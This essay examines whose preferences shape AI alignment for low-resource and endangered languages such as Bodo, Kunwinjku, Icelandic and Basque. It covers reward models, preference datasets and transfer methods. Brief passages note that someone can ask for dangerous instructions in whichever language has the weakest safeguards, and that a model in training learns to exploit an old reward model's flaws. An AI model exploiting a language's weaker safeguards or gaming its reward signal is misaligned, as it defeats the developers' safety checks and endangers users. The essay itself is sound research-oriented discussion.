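# Whose preferences count when AI models are aligned for speakers of low-resource and endangered languages

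## How language models are aligned, and which languages are at issue

A language model is an AI system that produces text, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Alignment is the work of training and testing these models so that they behave as some people want. Developers do most of this work in English and a few other large languages, which does not settle whose wishes should shape a model's behaviour when someone addresses it in one of the world's several thousand smaller languages.

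Suppose a woman in Assam, in north-east India, asks a chatbot in Bodo about her elder brother, who wants to sell the family's field now that their father has died. The chatbot replies in passable Bodo that she should tell him plainly what she wants and see a lawyer if he won't listen. That may be good advice. But if no Bodo speaker has ever compared two of the model's answers and marked the better one, the frankness of the reply and its assumption that a lawyer belongs in a family quarrel come from judgements that other people made about other conversations, most of them in English. The example is invented, but the arrangement is common. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes researchers and practitioners in poorer countries who take models "off the shelf", with safety filters that developers designed in English, while the people around them write in low-resource languages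 (languages with little digital text or labelled data) or in mixtures such as Hindi-English.

### Where somebody's judgement enters a model

The earliest choice is the training text. A developer trains a model to predict the next word across a huge body of writing, and whoever assembles that writing decides which languages the model learns from. English is the first language of about 5% of people, yet it made up 93% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024). The little text that exists in smaller languages may also be poor. Stanford University (2025), introducing a policy paper on the subject, describes most major models as built from English or from poor local-language data. One cause, according to Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), is that well-meaning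 people publish machine translations they lack the skill to check, and developers later collect the errors as training text.

After this stage, a model continues text rather than answering as an assistant would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produces the right name, then continues with text about senators, a gambling statute and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

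In part of that further training, the developer trains the model to imitate good replies to sample questions, written by people or other models. Whoever writes these examples determines how long and how polite a reply should be, and how readily it should give an opinion. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) found that the datasets for this step are almost entirely in English. Even some languages of wealthy countries are short of such data. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) uses Norwegian Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian, as its test case of a lower-resource language.

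An annotator, someone who labels data for pay or as a volunteer, then reads a question with two answers and marks the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data, and they count as native preference data when speakers write and judge them in their own language. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a comparison made by another model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's judgements are consistent but biased. That bias is a bigger problem for a small language, because the developer has hardly anyone who could notice it.

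### From comparisons to a score

No annotator can read every answer that a model produces in training. Developers therefore use the preference data to build a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

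Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the probability that a judge prefers A is one half. It rises to 73% if A's score is one point higher and 95% if it is three points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

The developer fits the reward model to the recorded pairs. For each pair, the reward model scores the answer the annotator chose and the one the annotator rejected, and the formula turns the two scores into a probability, P, of the annotator's actual choice. A training algorithm then adjusts the reward model to raise P, formally by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs. This penalty is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

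The language model then writes answers to new questions, the fitted reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers also add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version.

The formula does not record who made each judgement. Suppose 1,000 people compare the same two answers, and 900 speakers of a large language all prefer A while 100 speakers of a small one all prefer B. The best fit is a probability of 0.9 for A, which means a lead of about 2.2 points, and further training pushes the language model towards A for everyone. In principle, because the score depends on the question as well as the answer, a reward model can score A higher when the question is in English and B higher when it is in Bodo. But this can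 only happen reliably if people have supplied judgements in Bodo. Without them, the Bodo scores are extrapolated from other languages, and *Relic* (2025) gives a case in which open reward models scored an unsafe Bodo answer above a safe one.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. This method uses the same preference data, so the result still depends on whose preferences were collected.

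The "human preferences" in a reward model are closer to some people's than to others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used 493 questions from American opinion surveys to test seven open reward models. It turned each model's scores into a spread of opinions for each question and measured how close that spread came to the answers of 60 social groups. Overall closeness depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with Southerners who had less formal education. Instructing the models to favour a given group did not remove the biases. These groups all came from one country and answered the same surveys, so the results are at most suggestive about Bodo speakers.

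### Rules, attacks and tests

Developers also write rules for how they intend their models to behave, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Lambert describes Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training models with such a document. A model criticises and revises its own answers against principles from the constitution, and the developer trains on the revisions. A model also picks the better of two answers using a principle, and these picks replace human preference data. A small group of authors can therefore shape a model's behaviour in languages that none of them reads. The authors need not be employees, as Anthropic has also experimented with principles that outside groups wrote.

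Before a model is released, testers try to make it misbehave to find its faults, a practice called red-teaming. The testers have to decide what counts as harm, and harms differ from place to place. For one public collection, Peppin and colleagues' laboratory paid annotators with native skills in eight languages (English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino) to write harmful requests and label each harm as "global", meaning recognised everywhere, or "local", meaning tied to a particular culture or history. Most languages have no such collection. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that nobody had red-teamed a model in Yoruba before, and its requests draw on ethnic insults and political rumours that circulate in Nigeria. A long list of covered languages can be misleading. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training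 Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked claims of coverage one language at a time and found that many did not hold up. In both groups of African languages they studied, the datasets had no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content.

The last of these judgements is evaluation, the scoring of a finished model on standard tests. Someone chooses the questions and the right answers, and very often a language model (an "LLM judge") grades the model's answers instead of a person. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the research, like the data, centred on English, and that the gap between English and other languages was growing.

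### The language gap

Peppin and colleagues use the term "language gap" for the difference between the few languages that models handle well and all the others. About 1,500 of the roughly 7,000 living languages have data that developers can easily get, and much of that data's quality is too poor for training. The amount of data depends less on how many people speak a language than on who had computers, money and schooling early, and on which languages governments backed or suppressed.

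The gap also tends to widen by itself. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, which favours languages in which models already write well. They measure progress with LLM judges, which are probably least reliable in languages with little data, so it is harder to tell there whether a change helped. The same sentence can also cost more to process in a less well-resourced script, because ChatGPT splits it into more tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. Researchers who might fix these problems often live where computing power is scarce. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), which covers 6,003 languages, found that wealth and infrastructure helped to predict how language AI developed, even after allowing for the AI resources a language already had.

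Peppin and colleagues work at Cohere, a company that builds multilingual models, so they benefit if the gap is taken seriously. But they openly acknowledge the limits of their own remedy. Their Aya project drew 3,000 collaborators from 119 countries and gathered more than 200,000 human-curated examples in 65 languages, which they believe makes it the largest participatory project in machine learning. Yet a few annotators often produced most of the data for a language. The Burmese team began with 35 keen volunteers, who withdrew after civil war broke out. French annotations may centre on France and leave out Québec or Senegal. It therefore matters how many speakers took part, and where they were from, when a developer reports that speakers judged the answers in some language.

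### Little text and few children

A language is low-resource when it lacks data, and endangered when parents stop passing it on to their children. Discussions of the gap often treat these two conditions as one, though they call for different remedies. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, add that "low-resource" makes sense only relative to a task, since a language may have enough text for a spelling checker but far too little for a chatbot.

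Yoruba, a language of south-western Nigeria and its neighbours, has tens of millions of speakers and is in no danger of disappearing, but it is still low-resource. *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (2025), a review of ten years' work, lists among the difficulties its tones and the accent marks used to write them. Size does not determine whether a language is endangered, either. Wixarika, a much smaller language of Mexico, has speakers in every generation, who make internet memes in it. Belarusian, by contrast, is an official language of a European state, with a press and a printed literature, yet UNESCO classes it as vulnerable, the label for languages that most children speak but only in some settings, such as the home.

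The label "endangered" belongs to a scale that a UNESCO expert group set out in *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), which grades languages chiefly by whether each generation passes them to the next.

| Grade | Degree | Who speaks the language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | All generations |
| 4 | Unsafe | Most children, though perhaps only in some settings |
| 3 | Definitively endangered | Parents and older people; children no longer learn it at home |
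| 2 | Severely endangered | Grandparents and older people; parents may understand it |
| 1 | Critically endangered | A few people of the great-grandparents' generation, seldom and often only in part |
| 0 | Extinct | Nobody |

An intermediate grade, "stable yet threatened", covers languages that all generations speak but that have lost ground to a dominant language in important settings. The group warned against relying on any single factor and listed eight others, including the number of speakers and their attitude to the language. UNESCO's *Atlas of the World's Languages in Danger* (2010) later sorted 2,500 languages into five categories, with "vulnerable" replacing "unsafe". A developer who wants native-speaker judges for alignment will find only adults at grade 3, and at grade 1 the last judges may remember the language only in part.

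In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird divides languages differently from the scale, into about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and a place in schools and offices, and about 6,500 oral ones. People who speak an oral language at home typically deal with outsiders in a contact language, a more widely spoken language such as English in northern Australia or Russian in Dagestan. Bird concludes that most language technology should target contact languages. If he is right, the model that matters for many communities is one that answers in a contact language rather than their own.

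### Whose preferences might count

Kunwinjku, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia with about 2,000 speakers, is the sort of language for which "ask the speakers" sounds like a complete answer. Its elders worry that the young are not acquiring its full vocabulary, much of which concerns the land. Bird found that a new standard spelling had made people less willing to write, since they now knew that there was a correct way and that they had not learned it. So even here someone has to decide which speakers to ask, and whether to ask anyone else. The people with some claim to be heard include:

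- fluent speakers, who can judge both the wording of an answer and its sense;
- partial speakers and learners, such as a Nigerian woman in Switzerland, in a story that Bird tells, who mixes some Yoruba into her English and wants to learn more. They may be the people with most use for a model;
- members of the community who no longer speak the language. Smart and colleagues point out that attachment can stay strong even where nobody is fluent;
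- later generations, who will inherit whatever record exists and cannot answer a survey;
- states and language academies, which set standards and sometimes owe services in the language, as Mexico and Bolivia do under their constitutions. A standard may also favour one dialect over its neighbours, as happens in the Caucasus;
- other users of the same model, because someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask for them in whichever language has the weakest safeguards;
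- the developer, who builds the model and decides whether to release it, usually without staff who know the language.

These groups will disagree with each other, and some are divided internally. UNESCO's group recorded that some speakers of endangered languages thought their own language backward and impractical, while others were working to revive it. It also recorded that speakers increasingly demanded control over research, including a right of veto.

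There are three competing views on how to settle such disagreements. The first is that a model should meet the same standards in every language, so that the woman in Assam gets the same protections as an English speaker. The second is that developers should collect the judgements of individual speakers of a language and base the model's behaviour in that language on them. The third is that the speech community, the people who share the language and the norms for using it, should have the authority to decide, including the authority to refuse a model altogether.

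## The first view: the same standards in every language

The first view is that a developer should decide once how a model behaves, in the languages where it has data and judges, and then extend that behavior to every other language the model can write. This builds on something hardly anyone disputes. A chatbot that won't tell an English speaker how to make a nerve agent shouldn't tell a Bodo speaker either, and it should respond to talk of suicide with the same care in both languages.

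The view concerns ordinary quality as well as danger. Údarás na Gaeltachta, a public agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, launched a ranking of how well AI models handle Irish. It said this matters because communities are less likely to take up tools that serve them badly. Someone who gets a worse answer in Irish than in English has a reason to ask in English next time.

Developers also have reasons not to leave everything to local judgement, even where they could collect it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes three problems with aligning AI to the preferences that people's choices reveal, and they apply equally to an annotator's choice between two answers. People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They also have preferences about how other people live, including other people's sexuality. And people may adapt to deprivation by wanting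 less, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose most speakers of a small language would like a chatbot to tell a gay teenager to be ashamed. A chatbot that followed the majority's preference would do so, even though the teenager is a speaker too. This seems the best argument for common standards, because collecting more data from the same community would not solve the problem.

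The other argument is that collecting preferences separately in a small language would take too much of its speakers' time. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that Okapi, a public dataset in 26 languages, has about 42,000 preference comparisons for each language. For Kunwinjku, which has 2,000 speakers, that would be 21 comparisons per speaker, including small children. When Samuel and colleagues hired five Norwegians to compare 300 pairs of long answers, each of them needed 15 to 20 hours, or three to four minutes a pair. At that pace, 42,000 comparisons would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours, with only one opinion on each pair. Developers should ideally also collect fresh judgements from time to time, because a model in training learns to exploit the flaws of an old reward model. If a language has only a few dozen fluent elders left,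 there are better uses for their time, such as recording them. Meanwhile, people are already typing questions to the model, with whatever protection it has.

### Carrying preferences across

The simplest method is to machine-translate English questions and preference pairs and train on the output. Okapi, from 2023, used a variation on this. Its developers translated English instructions, had a model answer them in each language, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that the resulting models did worse than multilingual models with no preference training, and suspect that the translations were the cause. Translated text carries traces of the original language, known as translationese, and a model that trains on it picks them up.

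Dang and colleagues at Cohere instead used stronger models to generate the pairs. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and obtained two answers to each. One model wrote its answer in English, which was then machine-translated, while a multilingual model wrote the other directly in the target language. A reward model then picked the better answer, rejecting the translated one 91% of the time, so training on these pairs largely trained the model to avoid translationese.

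They used the pairs to train Aya 23 8B, a 2024 model covering 23 languages, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare its new answers with its old ones. When the preference data was only in English, the trained model won 46% of comparisons across the 23 languages and lost 39%, with the rest tied. With the same amount of data spread over five languages, it won 54% and lost 36%. The 18 languages missing from that data gained just as much. The win rate in English also rose, from 47.5% to 53%, when the data covered all 23 languages, even though only a twenty-third of it was in English.

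Preferences carry over between languages, and more source languages help. But the 18 "unseen" languages were unseen only in preference training. Aya 23 had already learned from text in all of them, so the result doesn't extend to a language the model can barely write. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts came disproportionately from Western users and that they did not distinguish dialects.

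No speaker compared the answers in that experiment. The developers of Qomhrá, an Irish-language model, also used synthetic preferences, but checked them against the judgements of first-language speakers. Checking takes speakers far less time than writing the whole dataset, but how much it shows depends on the question they are asked. A speaker can confirm that one answer is in better Irish than another without saying whether she would want the advice in it.

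A third method leaves the preference data in its original language, trains a reward model on it, and uses that reward model to score answers in another language. This can work because the reward model starts from a language model trained on text in both languages. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Reuse Your Rewards* on summaries in six languages and open-ended conversation in three. Native or advanced speakers judged some of the results. For the best language pairs, they preferred answers from the model trained with the reward model to answers from the model without that training more than 70% of the time.

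Reward models trained in another language sometimes gave better results than those trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that every reward model has accidental biases, such as scoring certain words higher. A model writing in the reward model's language can learn to repeat those words, but one writing in another language rarely produces them. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the words in a text alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model worked in its own language and 63% when it worked in another.

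The method assumes that a good answer in English is still good in Spanish. Wu and colleagues call this a weak assumption, meaning one that is easily met, but concede in a footnote that judgements may differ where culture matters. The method also needs a reward model that works in the second language. All six languages in their study are widely spoken, but *Relic* found that reward models trained on high-resource languages often perform unreliably in low-resource Indian ones.

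*MPO* (2025) goes further and uses the dominant language as the standard for the others. In English, a well-aligned model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one by some margin, and the method trains the model until its margin in each other language matches. This is desirable for a request about nerve agents, but where the English margin reflects a local view of what is offensive, the training copies that view as well.

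### A hundred judgements

Lin and colleagues start from the objection that a small language has some preference data, just very little. They use meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a model can learn a new language's preferences quickly. In each round, the training algorithm picks a few data-rich languages. For each of them it takes a small trial step of training on some of that language's comparisons, then measures the model's errors on fresh comparisons in the same language. It then shifts the starting point so that the errors after the trial step would be smaller. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the parameters ω that minimise

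$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L_\tau\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla L_\tau(\omega)\big)\right]$$

where τ is a language, L_τ is the penalty for getting that language's recorded preferences wrong, and α is the size of the trial step. The expression inside the round brackets is the model after its step. With α set to zero there is no step, and the formula describes ordinary joint training on all the languages, which rewards a model for being good on average rather than for being quick to adapt.

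Lin and colleagues meta-trained a small model (270 million parameters) on four Romance languages, then gave it 100 comparisons in an unrelated or distantly related language. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the resulting model beat the original.

| Language | Meta-learning, then 100 comparisons | Joint training, then 100 comparisons | 100 comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|
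| Arabic | 75 | 61 | 54 |
| Slovak | 80 | 70 | 64 |
| Indonesian | 77 | 64 | 49 |
| Malayalam | 65 | 57 | 54 |
| Kannada | 78 | 57 | 59 |

The advantage shrinks in a larger model. With 7.1 billion parameters and French as the target, the three figures were 60, 58 and 52. The advantage can also disappear when data is plentiful. With 40,000 comparisons, joint training did better in the larger model, but small languages have little data. Whether the languages were related also mattered surprisingly little. A model that had trained on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada adapted to French about as well as one that had trained on Romance languages.

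The result that makes transfer look most promising for small languages is also a reason to consult their speakers. At the Norwegian annotators' pace, 100 comparisons take five to seven hours. If 100 are enough, the argument about labour is much weaker, because speakers of Kunwinjku could supply them in a day and a developer could no longer say that asking those speakers is impractical.

It doesn't yet show that consulting them works, though. The comparisons came from Okapi, where ChatGPT did the ranking, and reward models trained on the full Okapi data for each language scored the answers to the test prompts. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to score well with a reward model trained on ChatGPT's rankings. A language with only 100 comparisons would not have enough data to train such a reward model, so nobody could repeat the test there in the same form.

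### Fluent, but by whose standards?

The Norwegian experiment is the clearest success in this literature. Samuel and colleagues wanted a model that wrote natural Norwegian, without using any Norwegian examples of good replies. They started with a model already trained on a great deal of Norwegian text and briefly trained it on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer questions. After that, they trained it only on its own Norwegian answers. The model wrote eight answers to each translated prompt, and a second model graded them in place of a reward model.

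The grading model, Mistral Nemo, wrote poor Norwegian, but this did not matter. The annotators found the trained model more fluent than Mistral Nemo in 92% of comparisons, and more fluent than a version trained on translated replies in 67.5%, counting ties as half a win. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight grading models, using an automatic fluency score, and found almost no correlation (0.07) between how well a grading model wrote Norwegian and how well the model trained with it did. They explain that the trained model could already write Norwegian and was never shown bad Norwegian that might have made its writing worse, so the grading model only had to understand the answers well enough to rank them.

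This is good news for languages with enough text, such as Norwegian, which has about five million speakers and researchers who had already trained models on it. Kunwinjku has neither, so a model has no fluency in it to preserve.

However, the judge had an English reference answer for each Norwegian answer it graded, and its criteria included correctness, safety and brevity. The idea of a good answer therefore came from English texts, even though the wording came from Norwegian ones. The annotators then said which answer was more fluent, but not which they would rather have received, because Samuel and colleagues were not studying that. They define fluency as natural, grammatical, readable text, and treat it as separate from an answer's other qualities.

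People who cite such results as progress in "alignment" for a language tend to conflate making a model fluent in it with making the model act as its speakers would wish. There is good evidence that these methods achieve the first, given enough text, but very little that they achieve the second. The human judges in Wu and colleagues' experiment came closest to testing the second, but they spoke widely used languages, and much of what they compared was summaries. Dang and colleagues took their conversation test from a set whose compilers had left out instructions with cultural or geographical references. This makes sense for comparing models across 23 languages, but it removes the questions on which speakers' wishes would be most likely to differ.

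Better fluency could even make matters worse for the woman in Assam, because the chatbot's advice about her brother may then sound like what a sensible Bodo speaker would tell her. When its Bodo is clumsy, she can tell that the advice comes from outside her community and discount it.

### Whose universals?

The usual philosophical objection to the first view is that "universal" standards reflect the values of the people who wrote them. Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models are a good test of this objection because they are long, public and meant to apply in every language. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version mostly explains its reasoning instead of laying down rules. Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that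 it keeps some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons.

The prohibition on biological weapons is about as universal as a rule can be, but other parts of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) are less so. The document compares the model Anthropic hopes for to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. People in Oslo, Makhachkala and rural Assam could all endorse that description and still disagree about whether such a person would tell a younger sister to confront her elder brother. A forum critique, *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, finds that the constitution stresses individual privacy, individual wellbeing and personal autonomy, and has nothing comparable about creating good communities. It calls this outlook WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It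 adds that many cultures regard their ethics as right for their own people and take no position on how very different societies should live. If so, the idea of one standard for everyone is itself specific to certain cultures.

That last step is weaker than it seems, because a rule with a local origin can still be one that everybody has reason to accept. Defenders of the first view can also adopt a weaker version of it, in which a shared minimum applies everywhere and local norms govern the rest, such as how to address an elder, what one owes a cousin, and how to speak about God. Some of Gabriel's ideas could support this version. He distinguishes the minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of finding the best scheme for everybody. He also thinks that people disagree less about the core of human wellbeing (health,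 safety, shelter, education, relationships) than about most moral questions.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which builds on Gabriel's article, describes the aim as a "global overlapping consensus" on principles that people could endorse from within very different traditions. It says this consensus has real value only if it comes out of deep and inclusive discussion, partly because people are entitled to a say in rules that affect them and partly because nobody has the whole truth. By that standard, a minimum standard that a company writes in San Francisco and applies in Bodo is a proposal for a consensus, though it may well be a good one. It would be perverse to leave a language without protections against mass-casualty weapons or the sexual abuse of children until the discussion had taken place.

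The thin version also has a practical problem that gets less attention. A reward model's single score mixes safety with tone, frankness, length and everything else the original judges liked, so a developer who carries the score into another language carries all of those preferences with it. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later, because the methods may influence which values they can encode. The transfer methods support his doubt to some extent. For example, *CONGRAD*, by Li, Vu and colleagues, addresses interference between languages in joint training by keeping only the preference examples with high "cross-lingual affinity", roughly those that help several languages at once. This is reasonable engineering, but some of the discarded examples may conflict because speakers of different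 languages want different things.

Separating the two layers would require data that labels each one. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) is an early attempt to build such data. It starts from 100 harmful requests in each language. Human annotators had labelled half of these as global harms and half as local ones. Models then generated many more requests of both kinds and, again, supplied the preferences.

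Even with such labels, the line between local custom and the shared minimum is hard to draw in the most important cases. Whether a daughter has a claim to her father's field is a question of kinship, which falls to local custom, but also of equal rights for women, which belong in the shared minimum. A developer who puts it in the minimum overrides the family's custom, but leaving it to custom may give the woman in Assam less protection than an English speaker would get. The first view is that both should get equal standards, but it doesn't specify which choice would achieve that.

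## The second view: count each speaker's own judgement

Bodo speakers have their own opinions on whether the family's field is a matter of women's rights or of custom. On the second view, a developer should collect those opinions and let them settle how the model behaves in Bodo.

The moral case for this view is that the answers concern the speakers' own brothers, fields and funerals, and the speakers are harmed by a bad answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, treat taking part as a matter of justice in itself, though they admit that people participate only in a limited sense when they give judgements but get no share of the profits.

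Speakers also know things that a developer can't look up. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to questions about social norms in their own societies. The Chinese speakers knew 96% offhand and the Arabic speakers knew all of them. The best of Google's top ten pages for each question scored, on average, 2.7 out of 10 on the Chinese questions and 2.3 on the Arab ones, probably because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows.

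An outsider also would not always recognise a good answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, an account of the company's work with that country, someone asks GPT-4 in Icelandic whether parents commonly put babies outdoors in a pram to nap. The model replies that they do, and that many parents think the fresh air is good for the child. An annotator in Houston could easily mark that answer down as dangerous.

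Kirk and colleagues tried to measure how far such judgements differ. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online marketplace for research participants. Each person described their values in a survey, then held about six conversations, some on controversial subjects, and used a sliding scale to score competing answers from a pool of 21 models. The models' ranking varied with participants' location. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

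Participants also disagreed with others from their own country, and people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed about the answers. The model that did best in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite out of four. This variation fits a view that counts individuals, but is a problem for anyone looking for a single national preference. Everyone in PRISM spoke English and nearly all wrote in it, so the differences are between people and places, not languages. Researchers still depend on PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on fitting models to individual users, notes that few datasets have the features such work needs.

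### Asking in the speakers' own languages

The CARE dataset, which is unrelated to the CARE Principles for Indigenous data governance, contains 3,490 questions about culture, mostly Chinese, Arab and Japanese. Guo and colleagues took many of them from existing collections. Native speakers studying abroad wrote others after reading posts about culture shock, a good way to find things that people at home never think to mention. Nine native speakers then rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. Guo and colleagues used the ratings to train smaller models to be more likely to give the best-rated answer to each question than the worst-rated one.

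The training helped mostly where a model already knew something about the culture. GPT-4o graded the results, and its grades correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. Llama 3.1 8B gained most, rising from 3.8 to 4.9 on the Chinese questions, while Mistral 7B only went from 2.34 to 2.35 on the Japanese ones. In most comparisons the CARE judgements helped more than general preference datasets, some of them many times larger. But extra training text helped far more than the judgements did. A version of Llama trained on additional Japanese text scored 5.7, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version, and the CARE judgements then added only 0.3.

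Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) describe *INDOPREF* as the first fully human-authored preference dataset for Indonesian, even though the language has over 200 million speakers. Fluent speakers wrote or adapted 522 prompts. Two groups of native annotators rated five answers to each prompt for relevance and fluency, and picked a favourite. Wiyono and colleagues then tested whether existing models could predict which of two answers the speakers had preferred. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This gives the first view some support, because nobody had fitted the model to these speakers. It still got a quarter of their choices wrong, though not always for cultural reasons, since it did worst on translation. Wiyono and colleagues also warn that their few annotators came from a narrow part of Indonesian society.

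Community Alignment, a collection from Meta, is far larger and covers five languages. The research behind it showed that, whichever speakers are asked, the answers they choose from may not include one that reflects their values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared the answers people chose with those that 21 models wrote. People in every country ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between an emphasis on security and an emphasis on self-expression. The models' English answers were almost entirely at the secular, self-expressive end, which matched only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, most sets contained no traditional answer.

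A judge can choose only among the answers on the screen. If the advice in all four is to see a lawyer, the woman in Assam cannot show that she would rather have an uncle speak to her brother. Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to ask one model for four answers that represent diverse values. They tested it with GPT-4o playing a judge who held a given set of values. Fine-tuning on ordinary sets of answers hardly moved a model towards those values. After fine-tuning on the diverse sets, the model beat its original version in about 70–90% of comparisons.

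Zhang and colleagues then collected the real judgements in this way, and had at least ten annotators judge each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore study disagreement over the same prompt, which they couldn't do with one annotator per prompt.

### Icelandic and Basque

These are all big languages. Iceland's work with OpenAI is the best-known attempt to do something similar for a small language, Icelandic, which has roughly 350,000 speakers. According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the work began in May 2022, when the country's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies. Miðeind, an Icelandic software company, then assembled 40 volunteers. GPT-4 produced four answers to each prompt, and a volunteer chose the best and edited it into an ideal answer.

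OpenAI reports that this produced results with 100 examples, whereas Miðeind's team had earlier trained GPT-3 on 300,000 and been disappointed. OpenAI gives no measurement, and the two attempts used different models as well as different methods. GPT-4 already wrote much better Icelandic than GPT-3. After one round, GPT-4 still made mistakes, and its reply about prams needed several grammar corrections.

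The trial is better evidence about language than about values. The Ministry said it aimed to estimate how much effort it takes to get a model to understand and write a small language. The partners have since supplied OpenAI with over four billion words of Icelandic text. Separately, the Ministry was preparing to ask the public what counts as toxic speech in Icelandic, which is closer to the second view. It argued that such decisions "should ideally not be left up to tech companies alone".

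Basque speakers have shown how quickly a small community can produce judgements when asked. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) found no Basque preference data and translated an English dataset of almost 64,000 samples instead. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues opened a website to any Basque speaker for 14 days and collected nearly 13,000 judgements. Participants chose which of two answers had better content and, separately, which was in better Basque. The prizes attracted cheats, whom the organisers had to find and ban. Most participants had a university degree.

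France has gone furthest in making this routine. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public service, built inside the French government, that lets anyone put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers.

| Collection | Languages | Judges | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | English | 1,500 | 8,011 rated conversations |
| CARE, by Guo and colleagues | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | 9, with 9 more as a check | about 31,700 rated answers |
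| IndoPref, by Wiyono and colleagues | Indonesian | two small groups | 4,099 pairs |
| Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons |
| French public service, in *compar:IA* | French (about 89%) | the general public | 250,000 votes |
| Basque website, by Sainz and colleagues | Basque | about 1,680 | 12,890 comparisons |

Of these languages, only Basque, which UNESCO's atlas lists as vulnerable, could be called endangered. Icelanders worry about the future of their language, but children still learn it at home. Basque is also fortunate in being co-official with Spanish in part of Spain, and Sainz and colleagues had 4.3 million documents to train on. They found that models without Basque text did badly whatever else the team tried. Together with the Icelandic and Japanese results, this suggests that collecting preferences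 works best for languages that already have plenty of text. None of these projects studied a language in a situation like Kunwinjku's.

### Adding up the judgements

Suppose a small language does get some judges, and the developer puts their choices in with everyone else's. There are 1,000 comparisons between a frank answer, A, and a deferential one, B. Speakers of a large language supplied 980 of them and chose A 80% of the time. Speakers of a small language supplied 20 and chose B 90% of the time. The pooled share for A is

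$$\frac{980 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.1}{1000} = 0.786$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a share p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p/(1−p)). The outcome depends on how the developer counts.

| What the developer counts | Share for A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| The large language only | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Every comparison equally | 0.786 | +1.30 |
| Each language equally | 0.45 | −0.20 |
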